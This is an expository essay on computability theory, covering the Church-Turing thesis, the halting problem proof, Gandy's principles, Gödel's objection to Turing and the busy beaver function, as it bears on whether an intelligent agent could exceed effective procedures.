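# Could a highly intelligent agent have abilities that no effective procedure can match?

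## What is an effective procedure, and what lies beyond it?

An effective procedure is a method that a person can follow to the right answer without understanding why it works. For example, a child who has learned the steps of long division can divide numbers that nobody has divided before, and a brilliant child has no advantage over a careful one. Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies such methods, took shape in the 1930s. Its central discovery was that for some families of definite questions, each with a right answer, no single effective procedure gets all the answers right.

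That discovery bears on what a very intelligent agent could do. Such an agent might only work faster than people and keep more in mind. Conceivably, it might also give reliably right answers where every procedure fails. Whether this is possible depends on what counts as a procedure and on how anyone could prove that no procedure can do a given task.

### Following rules

Logicians use "effective" as a technical term, with "mechanical" and "systematic" as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised December 2023) lists four conditions for a method to be effective. It must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, each written in finitely many symbols. It must produce the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error. A person must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. It must require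 no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers meets all four. You divide the larger number by the smaller, then divide the smaller by the remainder, and keep dividing each divisor by the latest remainder until the remainder is zero. The last divisor is the answer. For 252 and 198, the remainders are 54, 36, 18 and 0, so the answer is 18. The remainders shrink at every step and cannot fall below zero, so the procedure always stops. Finding this method took insight, and so does seeing why it works, but carrying it out takes none. Floridi, in *Turing vs. Super-Turing*, imagines the worker as an idiot savant, patient and meticulous, with as much stationery and time as the job needs.

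A procedure can be effective without being practical. The truth-table test of elementary logic checks whether a formula is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. For n variables the table has 2ⁿ rows, so with 300 variables it has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. The test is still an effective procedure, because the conditions allow any finite amount of time and paper.

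The definition of a task specifies which answers are right, while a procedure is a set of instructions that produces them. Mathematicians express the definition as a function, which pairs each input with its right answer. For the truth-table test, the function pairs every formula that is always true with 1 and every other formula with 0. One can have a definition of a task without having a procedure for it, and everything that follows depends on that possibility.

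### Turing's machine

The fourth condition is the awkward one, because "no insight" is not a mathematical notion. This vagueness does little harm when people are inventing procedures, since they can recognise one when they see it. But proving that a task has *no* procedure requires an exact account of all possible procedures.

The need for an exact account of effective procedures became pressing in 1928, when the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the Entscheidungsproblem ("decision problem") the main problem of mathematical logic. The problem was to find an effective procedure that decides, for any formula of a basic system of logic, whether the formula is provable. Hilbert and Ackermann expected that one existed. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) gave an exact account of effective procedures and used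 it to prove that no such procedure exists.

Turing modelled his machine on a clerk doing sums. A Turing machine has a tape, which stands for the clerk's paper, divided into squares that each hold one symbol or a blank. The machine examines one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states, which stand for the clerk's state of mind. A finite rule table lists, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write in the square, which way to move and which state to enter next. Nothing else affects what happens. The table below defines a complete machine for adding two numbers, each written as a row of strokes, with one blank square between them.

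| State | Symbol in the square | Write | Then | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | stroke | move right | A |
| A | blank | stroke | move right | B |
| B | stroke | stroke | move right | B |
| B | blank | blank | move left | C |
| C | stroke | blank | stop | none |

To add 2 and 1, the machine starts in state A on the leftmost stroke of a tape with two strokes, a blank and one more stroke. It passes over the first two strokes, writes a stroke in the blank, moves past the last stroke, steps back and erases it. This takes six steps and leaves three strokes. The machine contains no knowledge of numbers, and the result is addition because people read the strokes as numbers.

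Some Turing machines never finish, such as the first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, a machine with a four-line table that alternates between printing 0 and 1 forever.

A function is computable if some Turing machine gives its value for every input, and uncomputable if none does. The machine may use as much tape and time as it needs, so a computable function may still be impossible to compute in practice. Some would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. The definition sets no limit on tape or time so that, if a function is uncomputable, no computer of the usual kind can compute it, however big.

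Turing also showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. A rule table is a finite string of symbols, so one can write it on a tape. The universal machine's tape has two regions, one for the rule table of the machine it imitates and one for a running record of what that machine would be doing. In each round, the universal machine looks up the current state and symbol in the record, finds the matching line in the table, and writes out the next stage of the record. It only needs to compare, copy, mark and erase. Floridi compares it to a single electric engine that could be a drill, a vacuum cleaner, a mixer or a motorbike, depending on the program that managed it. Almost every modern computer is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory.

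### The Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever an effective procedure can calculate. It is named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, who proposed an equivalent claim in the same year. The converse is easy to show, since a person can work through any rule table by rote.

The thesis equates an informal notion with an exact one, so Turing did not think anyone could prove it. He wrote that all arguments for it are fundamentally appeals to intuition, and he later placed such claims "between a theorem and a definition". Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich offered a proof from axioms in 2008, but such a proof convinces only those who already accept that the axioms correctly describe effective calculation.

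Even so, almost all logicians accept the thesis. One reason is that independent definitions agree. Church had two, one that built functions up from simpler ones by recursion and another that used a calculus of repeated substitution. Emil Post, working separately, imagined a worker who marks and unmarks boxes. All three definitions pick out exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. The class doesn't grow if the machine has several tapes, or a tape in more dimensions, or can branch into every possible next step at once. The other reason is that in ninety years nobody has produced a procedure that people would agree to call effective and that no Turing machine can match.

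Both reasons have critics. Georg Kreisel, a logician, asked what rules out a systematic error, since the definitions' agreement proves nothing if they all share the same mistake. A class of functions had looked complete before and turned out not to be. The "primitive recursive" functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923, include addition, multiplication, powers and most of ordinary arithmetic, but in 1928 Ackermann described a function outside the class that anyone could calculate by rote. This precedent is a reason for modesty, though that gap was found within five years. Turing relied less on agreement or track record than on a direct analysis of what a human calculator can do at each step. Kurt Gödel, who had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" in conversation, changed his mind after seeing Turing's version.

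### A task that no program can perform

We can prove that uncomputable functions exist by counting. Programs are finite texts, so we can put them all in a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can contain all the real numbers. Each real number has an endless string of digits, and each string gives a function (the nth digit for input n), so there are more functions than programs to compute them. The halting problem provides an example of an uncomputable function that people would want to compute, which the counting proof does not.

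The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. The American logician Martin Davis formulated it in the early 1950s, though textbooks tend to credit Turing. Turing had worked on closely related problems, such as deciding whether a given machine will ever print a 0. No program can solve the halting problem, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

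1. Suppose that somebody has written a program H that performs it. Given the text of any program P and any input x, H always stops. It prints "halts" if P would stop on x, and "never halts" if P would run for ever.
2. A program is a finite text, so it can serve as input to a program, even to itself. H must therefore answer for the pair (P, P), that is, whether P stops when its input is its own text.
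3. Use H to write a new program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H on the pair (P, P) and waits for the answer. If the answer is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "never halts", D stops at once.
4. D is an ordinary program. It consists of H, an instruction to copy the input, and one fork at the end.
5. Now run D on its own text. D begins by running H on the pair (D, D), and H prints one of its two answers.
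6. If H prints "halts", D goes into its loop and never stops. H was wrong.
7. If H prints "never halts", D stops. H was wrong again.
8. So H gives a wrong answer about at least one run, which contradicts step 1. There is no such program.

D is peculiar only relative to H, and the argument doesn't require a program that is forever beyond understanding. A programmer who spots the mistake can patch H to give the right answer for D, but the patched program is a new candidate with a D of its own. H also fails if it runs forever on the input (D, D), because D then runs forever too and H never gives the right answer, "never halts". A program that is never wrong about halting must therefore sometimes give no answer.

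The argument rules out Turing machines, and therefore programs in every ordinary programming language. The conclusion that no effective procedure will work also requires the Church–Turing thesis.

The same style of argument also gives the thesis some support against the precedent of 1928. One can construct a computable function outside a class like the primitive recursive functions by listing programs for all of them and defining a new function whose value for input n is one more than the value the nth program gives for n. The new function differs from every function on the list, and one can calculate it by rote because every program on the list stops. This method fails for Turing machines because one would first have to remove every machine that fails to answer for some input and keep all the rest, which no effective procedure can do. If one could, the new function would be computable, its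 own program would be somewhere on the list, and its value at that position would have to be one more than itself.

### Waiting for an answer

Showing that a program halts is generally easier than showing that it runs forever. If a program halts, anyone can find this out by running it on a universal machine, which simulates it step by step and eventually stops. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the run and count the steps.

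If the program never halts, no such moment comes. After a million steps, an observer knows only that the program has not halted yet, and it may halt at the next step. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The program would eventually halt if the conjecture were false, but watching it run could never prove the conjecture true.

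No computable rule can give, for every program and input, a number of steps by which the run will have stopped if it ever stops. Such a rule would let a program solve the halting problem, which no program can do: it would compute the number, run the given program for that many steps, and answer "never halts" if it was still running. Some short programs run for a very long time before stopping, and as programs get longer, the longest of these finite runs eventually exceed any limit that a program could calculate in advance.

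People can prove that some programs never halt. For example, the machine that alternately prints 0 and 1 never halts, because no line in its table leads to a stop. But any effective procedure that produces only correct proofs of this kind must miss some programs that never halt. If it missed none, we could solve the halting problem by running it alongside any program and waiting until either the program stopped or a proof appeared that the program never stops.

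### Every finite table is computable

Only functions with infinitely many inputs can be uncomputable, so no single question is uncomputable, however hard it is. For example, a given program either halts on a given input or never does, so either a program that just prints "halts" or one that just prints "never halts" gives the right answer. The question is computable even if nobody knows which of the two is right, because computability requires only that a correct program exist.

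The same goes for any finite batch of questions. A thousand questions about halting have 2 to the power of 1,000 possible lists of answers, one of which is correct. An ordinary program can store that list and look up each answer, which requires no insight. For the same reason, every number with finitely many decimal digits is computable.

Every program that attempts the halting problem gives a wrong answer, or none, in infinitely many cases. If a program failed in only finitely many cases, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that never fails, which is impossible. The problem can, however, be solved in principle for real computers, because their memory is limited. A machine with a fixed memory of n bits can be in at most 2ⁿ states, and if it returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will repeat itself forever. A second machine with enough memory and time could therefore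 decide whether the first one halts. The halting problem is unsolvable only when a single method must work for all programs, with no limit on the memory they may use.

An agent with a *non-algorithmic ability* would reliably give the right values of an uncomputable function. By the argument just given, the claim that someone has this ability goes beyond any finite list of right answers, because it covers what the agent would say in an unlimited number of cases.

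### What the thesis leaves open

The Church–Turing thesis does not exclude an ability that no effective procedure can match, though people often write as if it did. The thesis is about what a person can calculate by following rules with paper and pencil. In 1936, a "computer" was a human clerk. George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey, in a standard textbook of 1974, described certain functions as "uncomputable by any past, present, or future real machine". If "uncomputable" means that no effective procedure gives the values, the claim is true but modest. Readers can easily mistake it for a discovery about machines in general, which neither Turing nor Church had made.

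In 1980 Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, explicitly distinguished what a machine can calculate from what a person can calculate by following rules. He noted that some imaginary machines obeying Newton's mechanics, with rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed, could calculate what no Turing machine can. As far as anyone knows, such machines do not exist, but the reason lies in physics and not in the meaning of "procedure". The agreement between Church's, Turing's and Post's definitions is evidence about rule-following, which all three were meant to describe, and not about the limits of machines.

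The *physical Church–Turing thesis* is the broader claim that no physical process can compute an uncomputable function. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed related principles in 1985. A common modern version is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. Whether the thesis is true depends on the laws of nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open. The encyclopedia also advises against the name because the physical claim has so little to do with what Church and Turing proposed.

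The thesis likewise does not establish what minds can achieve through insight, because the fourth condition in the definition of an effective procedure excludes insight. To conclude from the thesis that a superintelligent agent could not solve the halting problem, we must also assume either that the agent's thinking amounts to an effective procedure, or that it is a physical process and the physical thesis is true. Either assumption may well be correct, but each needs its own argument, which the mathematics of 1936 does not provide.

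*Hypercomputation* is the hypothetical computation of uncomputable functions by any means. An *oracle*, which Turing introduced in 1939, is an imagined component that answers every question of one fixed kind in a single step. The definition doesn't specify how it does this.

Mathematicians have described many models of hypercomputation, which would compute more than Turing machines do. Floridi argues that these models do not refute the Church–Turing thesis, although some computer scientists thought they did. The thesis is only about effective procedures, and the models he considers do not use them. They need either infinitely many parts or parts of infinite precision, and nobody could write down what they do as a finite list of steps for a patient clerk to follow.

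The halting proof does not rule out an oracle either. Suppose H is an oracle for the halting problem of ordinary programs. We can still connect H to the fork in step 3 to build D, but D is no longer an ordinary program because it contains H, which is not a program. H only answers questions about ordinary programs, so step 4 fails and no contradiction arises.

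## Why would a finite agent be confined to effective procedures?

An oracle can solve the halting problem because its definition doesn't specify what it is made of. An actual agent has a limited number of parts and can take in and change only a limited amount at a time. Turing argued that limits like these ensure that any result a clerk reaches by doing sums is computable, and Gandy later extended the argument to machines. If the argument also holds for thinkers, no amount of intelligence would let a finite agent do what no effective procedure can. Gödel doubted that it holds for thinkers because their minds develop over time.

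### Turing's premises

Turing (1936, section 9) asked what processes a person can carry out in computing a number. He assumed the person writes on a strip of paper divided into squares, since arithmetic doesn't require two-dimensional paper.

Turing first assumed that the clerk uses finitely many different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would differ by an arbitrarily small amount. A footnote makes this exact by treating a symbol as a patch of ink inside a square and measuring the distance between two symbols by the work needed to shift the ink of one until it matches the other. Any infinite collection of such patches contains pairs that are arbitrarily close together, and a clerk with any limit to his eyesight will confuse some of them. The assumption restricts the clerk very little, because he can use a row of simple symbols in place of a complicated one.

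The clerk can also take in at most a fixed number of squares at once, which Turing called B. We cannot tell at a glance, for example, whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The clerk's gaze moves no more than a fixed distance from one look to the next. He changes only one symbol at a time, so he makes larger changes in a series of small ones.

The most disputed premise is that only finitely many of the clerk's states of mind need to be taken into account. Turing argued, as he had for symbols, that if there were infinitely many states, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. He added that a clerk who lacks a complicated state of mind can write more on the paper instead. The last premise is that the symbols in view and the clerk's present state of mind together determine his next action and next state of mind.

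A machine follows almost directly from these premises. Suppose the clerk knows 50 symbols, counting the blank, sees ten squares at a time and has a million states of mind. There are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, ways to fill ten squares, so there are about 10²³ possible combinations of what he sees and his state of mind. Each combination determines what he does next, so a list with one line per combination is a rule table. The table defines a machine that reads ten squares at a time. An ordinary Turing machine reads only one, but it can simulate this machine by visiting the ten squares in turn and using its internal state to keep track of what it has read.

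The argument does not depend on the clerk being unintelligent. The numbers 50, ten and a million matter only because they are finite. An agent with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states of mind that could take in a whole library at a glance would need a much longer table, which could embody any amount of expertise, but the table would still be finite. The definition of an effective procedure excludes insight, but the premises here do not. The clerk may use any amount of insight in passing from one state to the next, provided that he would do the same whenever he was in that state with those symbols in view. So the argument, if it applies to thinkers at all, is a more serious obstacle to a non-algorithmic ability than the Church–Turing thesis is. Anyone who believes that a finite agent could have such an ability must reject one of the premises.

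Turing also offered a version of the argument that doesn't rely on states of mind. The clerk doing the calculation gets up from his desk after every step and forgets all about the work. Before leaving, he writes a note of instructions that will enable him to carry out one more step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape together form a finite text containing everything that matters about the state of the calculation. Each text determines the next, and a machine can write out the whole series if the rule connecting them can be stated in formal logic.

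A clerk doing long division can obviously work this way. It is less obvious that a mathematician halfway to a new idea could put everything she needs in a note and continue the next day with no memory of her work. The version with notes is therefore a more convincing account of calculation than the original, but a less convincing account of thought.

### Gandy's machines

Some of Turing's premises, such as the premise that the clerk changes only one symbol at a time, are about people. A machine could in principle print any number of symbols at once. Gandy therefore looked for premises that would also cover machines, and published the result in 1980. Sieg and Byrnes (1999) explain in *An abstract model for parallel computations* that Turing traced the clerk's limits to human memory, while Gandy used physics to justify the limits on machines.

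His guiding example was John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every tick, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Billions of cells may change at once, but a clerk can still work out the next position one cell at a time, because each cell's new state depends only on its own old state and those of its eight neighbours.

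Gandy's four principles describe machines for which this kind of simulation always works. In *Physical Computation* (2007), Copeland and Shagrir paraphrase them roughly as follows.

1. The machine is always in some state that has a finite description, and a fixed rule leads from each state to the next.
2. A state may consist of parts that have parts of their own, but there is a fixed limit to how complex this nesting can get.
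3. One can put every state together from basic parts of limited size, drawn from a limited number of types.
4. What happens to any part in one step depends only on a limited neighbourhood of that part.

The fourth principle, which Gandy called local causation, rests on the physical assumptions that a machine's parts have a minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. During one step, therefore, only things within a certain distance can affect a part, and only a limited number of parts fit in that space.

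Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a machine satisfying all four principles can. The theorem covers much more than a fixed number of Turing machines running in parallel, because the number of working parts may grow without limit and several may act on the same stretch of tape at once.

Without local causation, a machine's rule could be "if there are n strokes on the tape, print 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not". Each state would be a simple row of strokes, and the machine would solve the halting problem in one step, because its rule of motion would already contain all the answers. Gandy remarked that weakening any of his principles significantly, in almost any way, makes every function calculable. He seems to have thought this absurd. Copeland and Shagrir do not, because they think every statement about what is computable is relative to some set of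 resources. They have a point, but the example shows that a single non-local rule could be enough to solve a problem that no effective procedure can.

The theorem is mathematical and does not establish that real machines satisfy the principles. Gandy claimed that they do only for "discrete deterministic mechanical devices", which move from one distinct state to another without chance. According to Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, he regarded his conclusion as relatively *a priori*, because it needed only very general assumptions about parts and causes. It does not cover random machines, or machines in a Newtonian world with no limit on speed. Gandy also excluded analogue devices, which work with continuously varying quantities, by declining to call them mechanical.

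Gandy came back to analogue devices in an unpublished manuscript of 1993, which Copeland and Shagrir quote at length. He claimed that to design an analogue machine that correctly determines which of the first thousand programs halt, someone would already need to know an upper limit on how long the halting ones take. Anyone who knew that limit would not need the machine, since they could run the programs for that long and see which had halted. Gandy put this claim forward as a challenge and did not think anyone could prove it without severely restricting what counts as an analogue machine. Copeland and Shagrir think the question is still open.

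Wilfried Sieg, a philosopher and logician, has since recast the analyses of Turing and Gandy as axioms. He treats both the human calculator and Gandy's machine as a set of states with a rule for moving between them. The axioms limit the size of what the rule can respond to and how far its effects can reach. Anything that satisfies the axioms can compute no more than a Turing machine, so the only question left about a given agent is whether it satisfies them. *A Category Theoretic Interpretation of Gandy's Principles for Mechanisms* (2019) extends this work with a proof that does not depend on representing the machine's states as any particular kind of mathematical object.

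Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, concludes that any physical system that outdoes Turing machines must break either the limit on the speed of signals or the limit on the smallness of parts. Copeland and Shagrir disagree. They describe two ordinary computers in an unusual kind of space-time, where one could complete infinitely many steps while the other waited a finite time. Both limits would hold, but Gandy's first principle would fail, because it requires each state to follow from the one immediately before it, and the state after infinitely many steps has no immediate predecessor. Whether our universe allows this is a question for physics, but Copeland and Shagrir seem to be right about the logic, so the premise of finiteness has to include a finite number of steps before each answer.

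### How much a finite volume can hold

Turing argued that there can be only finitely many states because, if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that they would be confused. Physics provides a stronger argument. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre can hold at most about 10³¹ bits of information. It can therefore be in at most about 2 to the power of 10³¹ distinguishable configurations, which is an enormous but finite number. The limit applies to brains as well as computer chips. It also weakens the case that analogue devices could do more than effective procedures, because a quantity with infinitely many distinguishable values would have to hold more information than the limit allows.

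A device that never grows is strictly weaker than a Turing machine, because a Turing machine can always use more tape. Suppose the task is to read a row of strokes, a blank, and a second row of strokes, and to determine whether the two rows are equally long. A Turing machine can do this for rows of any length by crossing off one stroke from each row in turn. A device that has N possible configurations and reads the strokes one at a time, without looking back, cannot. The first row can have any of the N + 1 lengths from 0 to N, so at least two of those lengths must leave the device in the same configuration. If the second row matches one of those two lengths, the device will give the same answer in both cases, and one of the answers will be wrong.

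For a litre of matter, this failure is guaranteed only with rows far too long for anyone to write down, so it has no practical importance, but it does bear on whether an agent could have non-algorithmic abilities. A finite table determines everything that a device with a fixed number of configurations does, and every finite table is computable. This is true even if the laws governing the device's changes are strange, as long as they leave nothing to chance. An agent that stays the same size therefore cannot have a non-algorithmic ability, however intelligent it is. Such an ability, if it is possible at all, would require an agent that can keep adding to itself or to its notes forever.

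### Gödel's objection

Gödel admired Turing's analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that nobody who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could choose a different concept. But according to *Turing's philosophical error?* (Hodges, 1998), he also spent much of his career looking for gaps in the argument. In 1972 he wrote a short note of three remarks, the third headed "A philosophical error in Turing's work".

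According to Gödel, Turing overlooked that "mind, in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". As people use abstract terms, Gödel wrote, they understand them more precisely and become able to grasp new ones. The number of terms and of distinguishable states of mind may be finite at any stage. But there may be systematic methods for continuing this development, and the number of states could grow towards infinity as people apply them. Turing's premise that the number of states is finite would then hold at each stage but not for the process as a whole.

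Gödel's favourite example came from set theory, where mathematicians extend the usual axioms with "axioms of infinity", each of which asserts that infinite sets of some very large kind exist. The stronger axioms can prove statements that the weaker ones cannot, and Gödel believed that people find these stronger axioms by thinking harder about what the word "set" means.

Sieg thinks Turing did not make this mistake, because he never set out to show that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. Turing was analysing calculation, and a clerk who is calculating properly should not be gaining new concepts on the way. His paper even leaves room for what Gödel had in mind. It defines an uncomputable sequence of 0s and 1s whose nth figure depends on whether the nth machine goes on producing digits forever. Turing wrote that, so far as anyone knew, it might be possible to calculate as many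 figures of this sequence as one liked, "but not by a uniform process". After enough figures, one would need "an essentially new method" to get any more, and Gödel's developing mind would always find one.

The objection therefore mostly fails as a criticism of Turing's paper. It is more interesting as an argument that a finite agent could exceed effective procedures, but a growing number of states is not enough for that, because a universal machine can imitate machines with any number of states. Suppose an agent develops according to some computable rule. A Turing machine can use the rule to write out a description of the agent at its first stage, imitate it for as long as that stage lasts, do the same for the second stage, and so on. This one unchanging program would reproduce the agent's entire development, including every new concept. If the agent also learns from the world around it,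 the program needs the same inputs, and anything uncomputable in the agent's answers must have come from those inputs.

The logician Hao Wang, who recorded many conversations with Gödel, raised this difficulty. *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022) reports that he thought the crucial point was how the mind develops, not how many states it has. If its stages are computably related, a computer that modifies itself could match it at every stage.

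Suppose that on day n an agent can correctly say, for each of the first n pairs on a numbered list of all programs and inputs, whether the program halts on that input. On any given day, the agent is a finite device with a finite table in its memory. But if it went on like this forever, it would eventually have and keep the right answer for each pair on the list, so it would have a non-algorithmic ability.

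Suppose that a program could produce, for any n, a full description of the agent on day n. To find out whether the 500th program halts on its input, we could get the description for day 500, simulate the agent on a universal machine, and read its answer. The same method would work for every other program and input, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No such program can exist, then, and although the agent is computable on each day, the way it changes from one day to the next is not.

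Gödel's proposal therefore requires a mind whose development follows no computable rule but still leads reliably to right answers. He knew that he could not point to one. In the 1972 note he conceded that the process of forming stronger axioms of infinity was far from understood well enough to count as a well-defined procedure. Constructing a procedure that somebody could actually carry out to get the values of an uncomputable function would take "a substantial advance in our understanding of the basic concepts of mathematics". In a version of the remark that Wang published in 1974, the missing element was a deeper understanding of the basic operations of the mind.

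Gödel's second concession to Wang matters more for physical agents. He said that Turing's argument becomes valid under two added assumptions. The first is that there is no mind separate from matter. The second is that the brain works basically like a digital computer, or that the laws of physics have a finite limit of precision in their observable consequences. Gödel thought it very likely that the brain works this way and practically certain that physical precision is limited. He rejected the first assumption as a prejudice of the time and expected science to disprove it, perhaps by finding that there are too few nerve cells to do what the mind observably does. So by Gödel's own account, his objection doesn't help anyone who thinks that minds are physical.

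Stephen Kleene, one of the founders of computability theory, called Gödel's idea "pie in the sky". He argued that an algorithm is a set of instructions that one person can communicate to another in full before the work begins. A method that depends on concepts nobody has yet formed is therefore not an algorithm. *Intuition and Ingenuity* defends Gödel on this point, since he was not proposing a new kind of algorithm. Gödel had said in the 1960s that there might be finite procedures that are not mechanical, and that their existence would have no bearing on whether Turing had defined mechanical procedures correctly. Such a procedure would use abstract terms on the basis of their meaning. Whoever carried it out would have to understand those terms better at each stage, so a list of instructions could not replace that understanding.

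## Can an ability beyond effective procedures be specified finitely, or even conceived?

Gödel could not say exactly how a mind would have to develop to outdo every effective procedure. There is a short argument that nobody could ever give an exact account of such an ability.

1. If someone can fully specify an ability in finite terms, the specification is a procedure.
2. By the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a procedure can.
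3. So nobody can fully specify, in finite terms, an ability to do what no Turing machine can.

The fact that people's sentences and thoughts are finite does not alone show that they cannot conceive of an ability beyond effective procedures. A repaired version of this argument does work, and it helps explain why non-algorithmic abilities are so hard to picture.

### Two ways to specify an ability

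Specifying an ability can mean either defining a task or giving a procedure for it. The Church–Turing thesis is about procedures, so it does not apply to an ability specified only by defining the task.

The halting function gives 1 for a computation that eventually stops and 0 for one that never does. This definition is finite, exact and covers every case, yet no effective procedure produces all the function's values. "An agent that always gives the right value of the halting function" is therefore a complete description of an ability that no Turing machine has.

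Some definitions of this kind are even shorter. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland considers numbers that, like π, a Turing machine can write out digit by digit. The task is to determine whether two such numbers are equal, given the programs that print them. An equals sign is enough to define this task, but no Turing machine can perform it for every pair. Comparing digits one by one will eventually reveal any difference, but if the numbers are equal, the comparison never ends.

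It can also be hard to tell whether a finite text is a procedure, because some instructions never lead to a result. *Effective Procedures* argues that no effective procedure can sort the effective ones from the rest, and that one can prove this without relying on the Church–Turing thesis. So a person could have complete instructions for a task without knowing whether they always lead to an answer.

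### The busy beaver function

The mathematician Tibor Radó invented the busy beaver function in 1962 as a simple example of an uncomputable function. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, write it as S(n). It is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, can take before halting if it starts on a blank tape (all 0s).

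The value for n = 1 is easy to work out. The machine starts in its only state, reading 0. If its rule for that situation is to halt, it halts on the first step. If not, it moves to the next square, which is also blank, and is still in its only state, so it does the same thing again forever. Therefore S(1) = 1. The next three values are 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. The five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps has this rule table:

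| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, enter B | write 1, move left, enter C |
| B | write 1, move right, enter C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, enter D | write 0, move left, enter E |
| D | write 1, move left, enter A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, enter A |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989, but it took another 35 years to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting.

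Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains how one would find S(n) in principle: list all the machines with n states, run each of them, discard those that never halt, and note the longest run among the rest. A clerk following these instructions would get stuck at discarding the machines that never halt, because no procedure can determine in every case whether a machine halts. The instructions are therefore another definition of S(n), not a procedure for computing it.

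People eventually carried out that instruction for five states. Each of the ten entries in a five-state table can take 21 forms, so there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, tables. Counting machines as the same if they differ only in the names of their states, or in entries they never use, reduces the number to 181,385,789. An online group of mostly amateur researchers wrote programs called deciders, each of which settles whether the machines in some large family halt. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting position, contains no halting situation, and is such that every step from inside the set leads to a situation also in the set. A machine that starts in such a set can never halt.

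None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ apparently chaotic steps before it settles into a loop. In 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys completed a proof covering all the machines, using Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Blanchard and colleagues remark that no universal decider exists, so the skill lies in inventing deciders that cover large families of machines.

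This success does not make S computable, because a program for S must give the right value for every n. With such a program, one could compute how long to run any machine started on a blank tape before concluding that it never halts, which would solve the halting problem for blank tapes. This would also solve the full halting problem, because for any program and input one can build a machine that writes the input on its blank tape and then runs the program.

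S also grows faster than any computable function. For any computable function f and any number n, one can build a machine that writes n on a blank tape, computes f(n), prints f(n) strokes, and halts. The printing alone takes at least f(n) steps. The part of the machine that computes f(n) and prints the strokes has a fixed number of states, say 1,000, whatever n is. Writing n takes roughly one more state for each binary digit, or about 20 states when n is a million. So a machine with about 1,020 states runs for more than f(1,000,000) steps. S(1,020) is therefore greater than f(1,000,000), and S(1,000,000) is greater still. The number of states needed grows much more slowly than n, so the same argument shows that S(n) is greater than f(n) for every larger n.

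No procedure can give even a loose upper bound on S(n) for every n, so a very rough version of the ability would also be non-algorithmic.

The six-state case shows how quickly S gets out of reach. The current lower bound uses tetration, which is repeated exponentiation. For example, 2↑↑4 is a tower of four 2s, 2^(2^(2^2)), which equals 65,536. In June 2025, mxdys proved that S(6) exceeds 2↑↑(2↑↑65,536). The number in brackets is a tower of 65,536 twos, and the bound is a tower whose height is that number. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, the machine behind this bound still held the record in autumn 2026, and on 30 October there were still 608 machines, counting equivalent ones once, that nobody had shown either to halt or to run forever.

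Some of the unresolved machines depend on hard problems in number theory. One of them, Antihydra, generates a sequence of whole numbers starting from 8. An even number x is followed by 3x/2 and an odd one by (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. The machine halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers occur as randomly as heads and tails, the chance that it ever halts is less than one in 10 to the power of 224 million. But nobody can prove that it never halts, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult unsolved problem about a similar sequence.

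When n is as large as 748, even Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, cannot prove the value of S(n) if it is consistent. People have built a machine with 748 states that searches through all the proofs in the theory and halts if it finds a contradiction. If someone could prove the value of S(748) in the theory, they could also prove in it that this machine never halts, and so that the theory is consistent. But Gödel proved that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

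The definition still picks out one number, because there are finitely many 748-state machines, each either halts or does not, and the halting runs therefore have a maximum length. Philosophers who hold that a mathematical statement is true only if somebody could prove it would not accept this reasoning. But anyone who accepts it must agree that a one-sentence definition can determine an answer that no known procedure or standard proof could produce.

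### Functions that nobody can define

The halting function and S are unusual among uncomputable functions in having definitions. A definition is a finite text, so one can list and number all the definitions in any exact language, just as one can with programs. By Cantor's argument, there are more functions than places on such a list, so most functions have no definition in that language. The computable functions also fit on a list, so even after excluding them, almost all the remaining functions have no definition.

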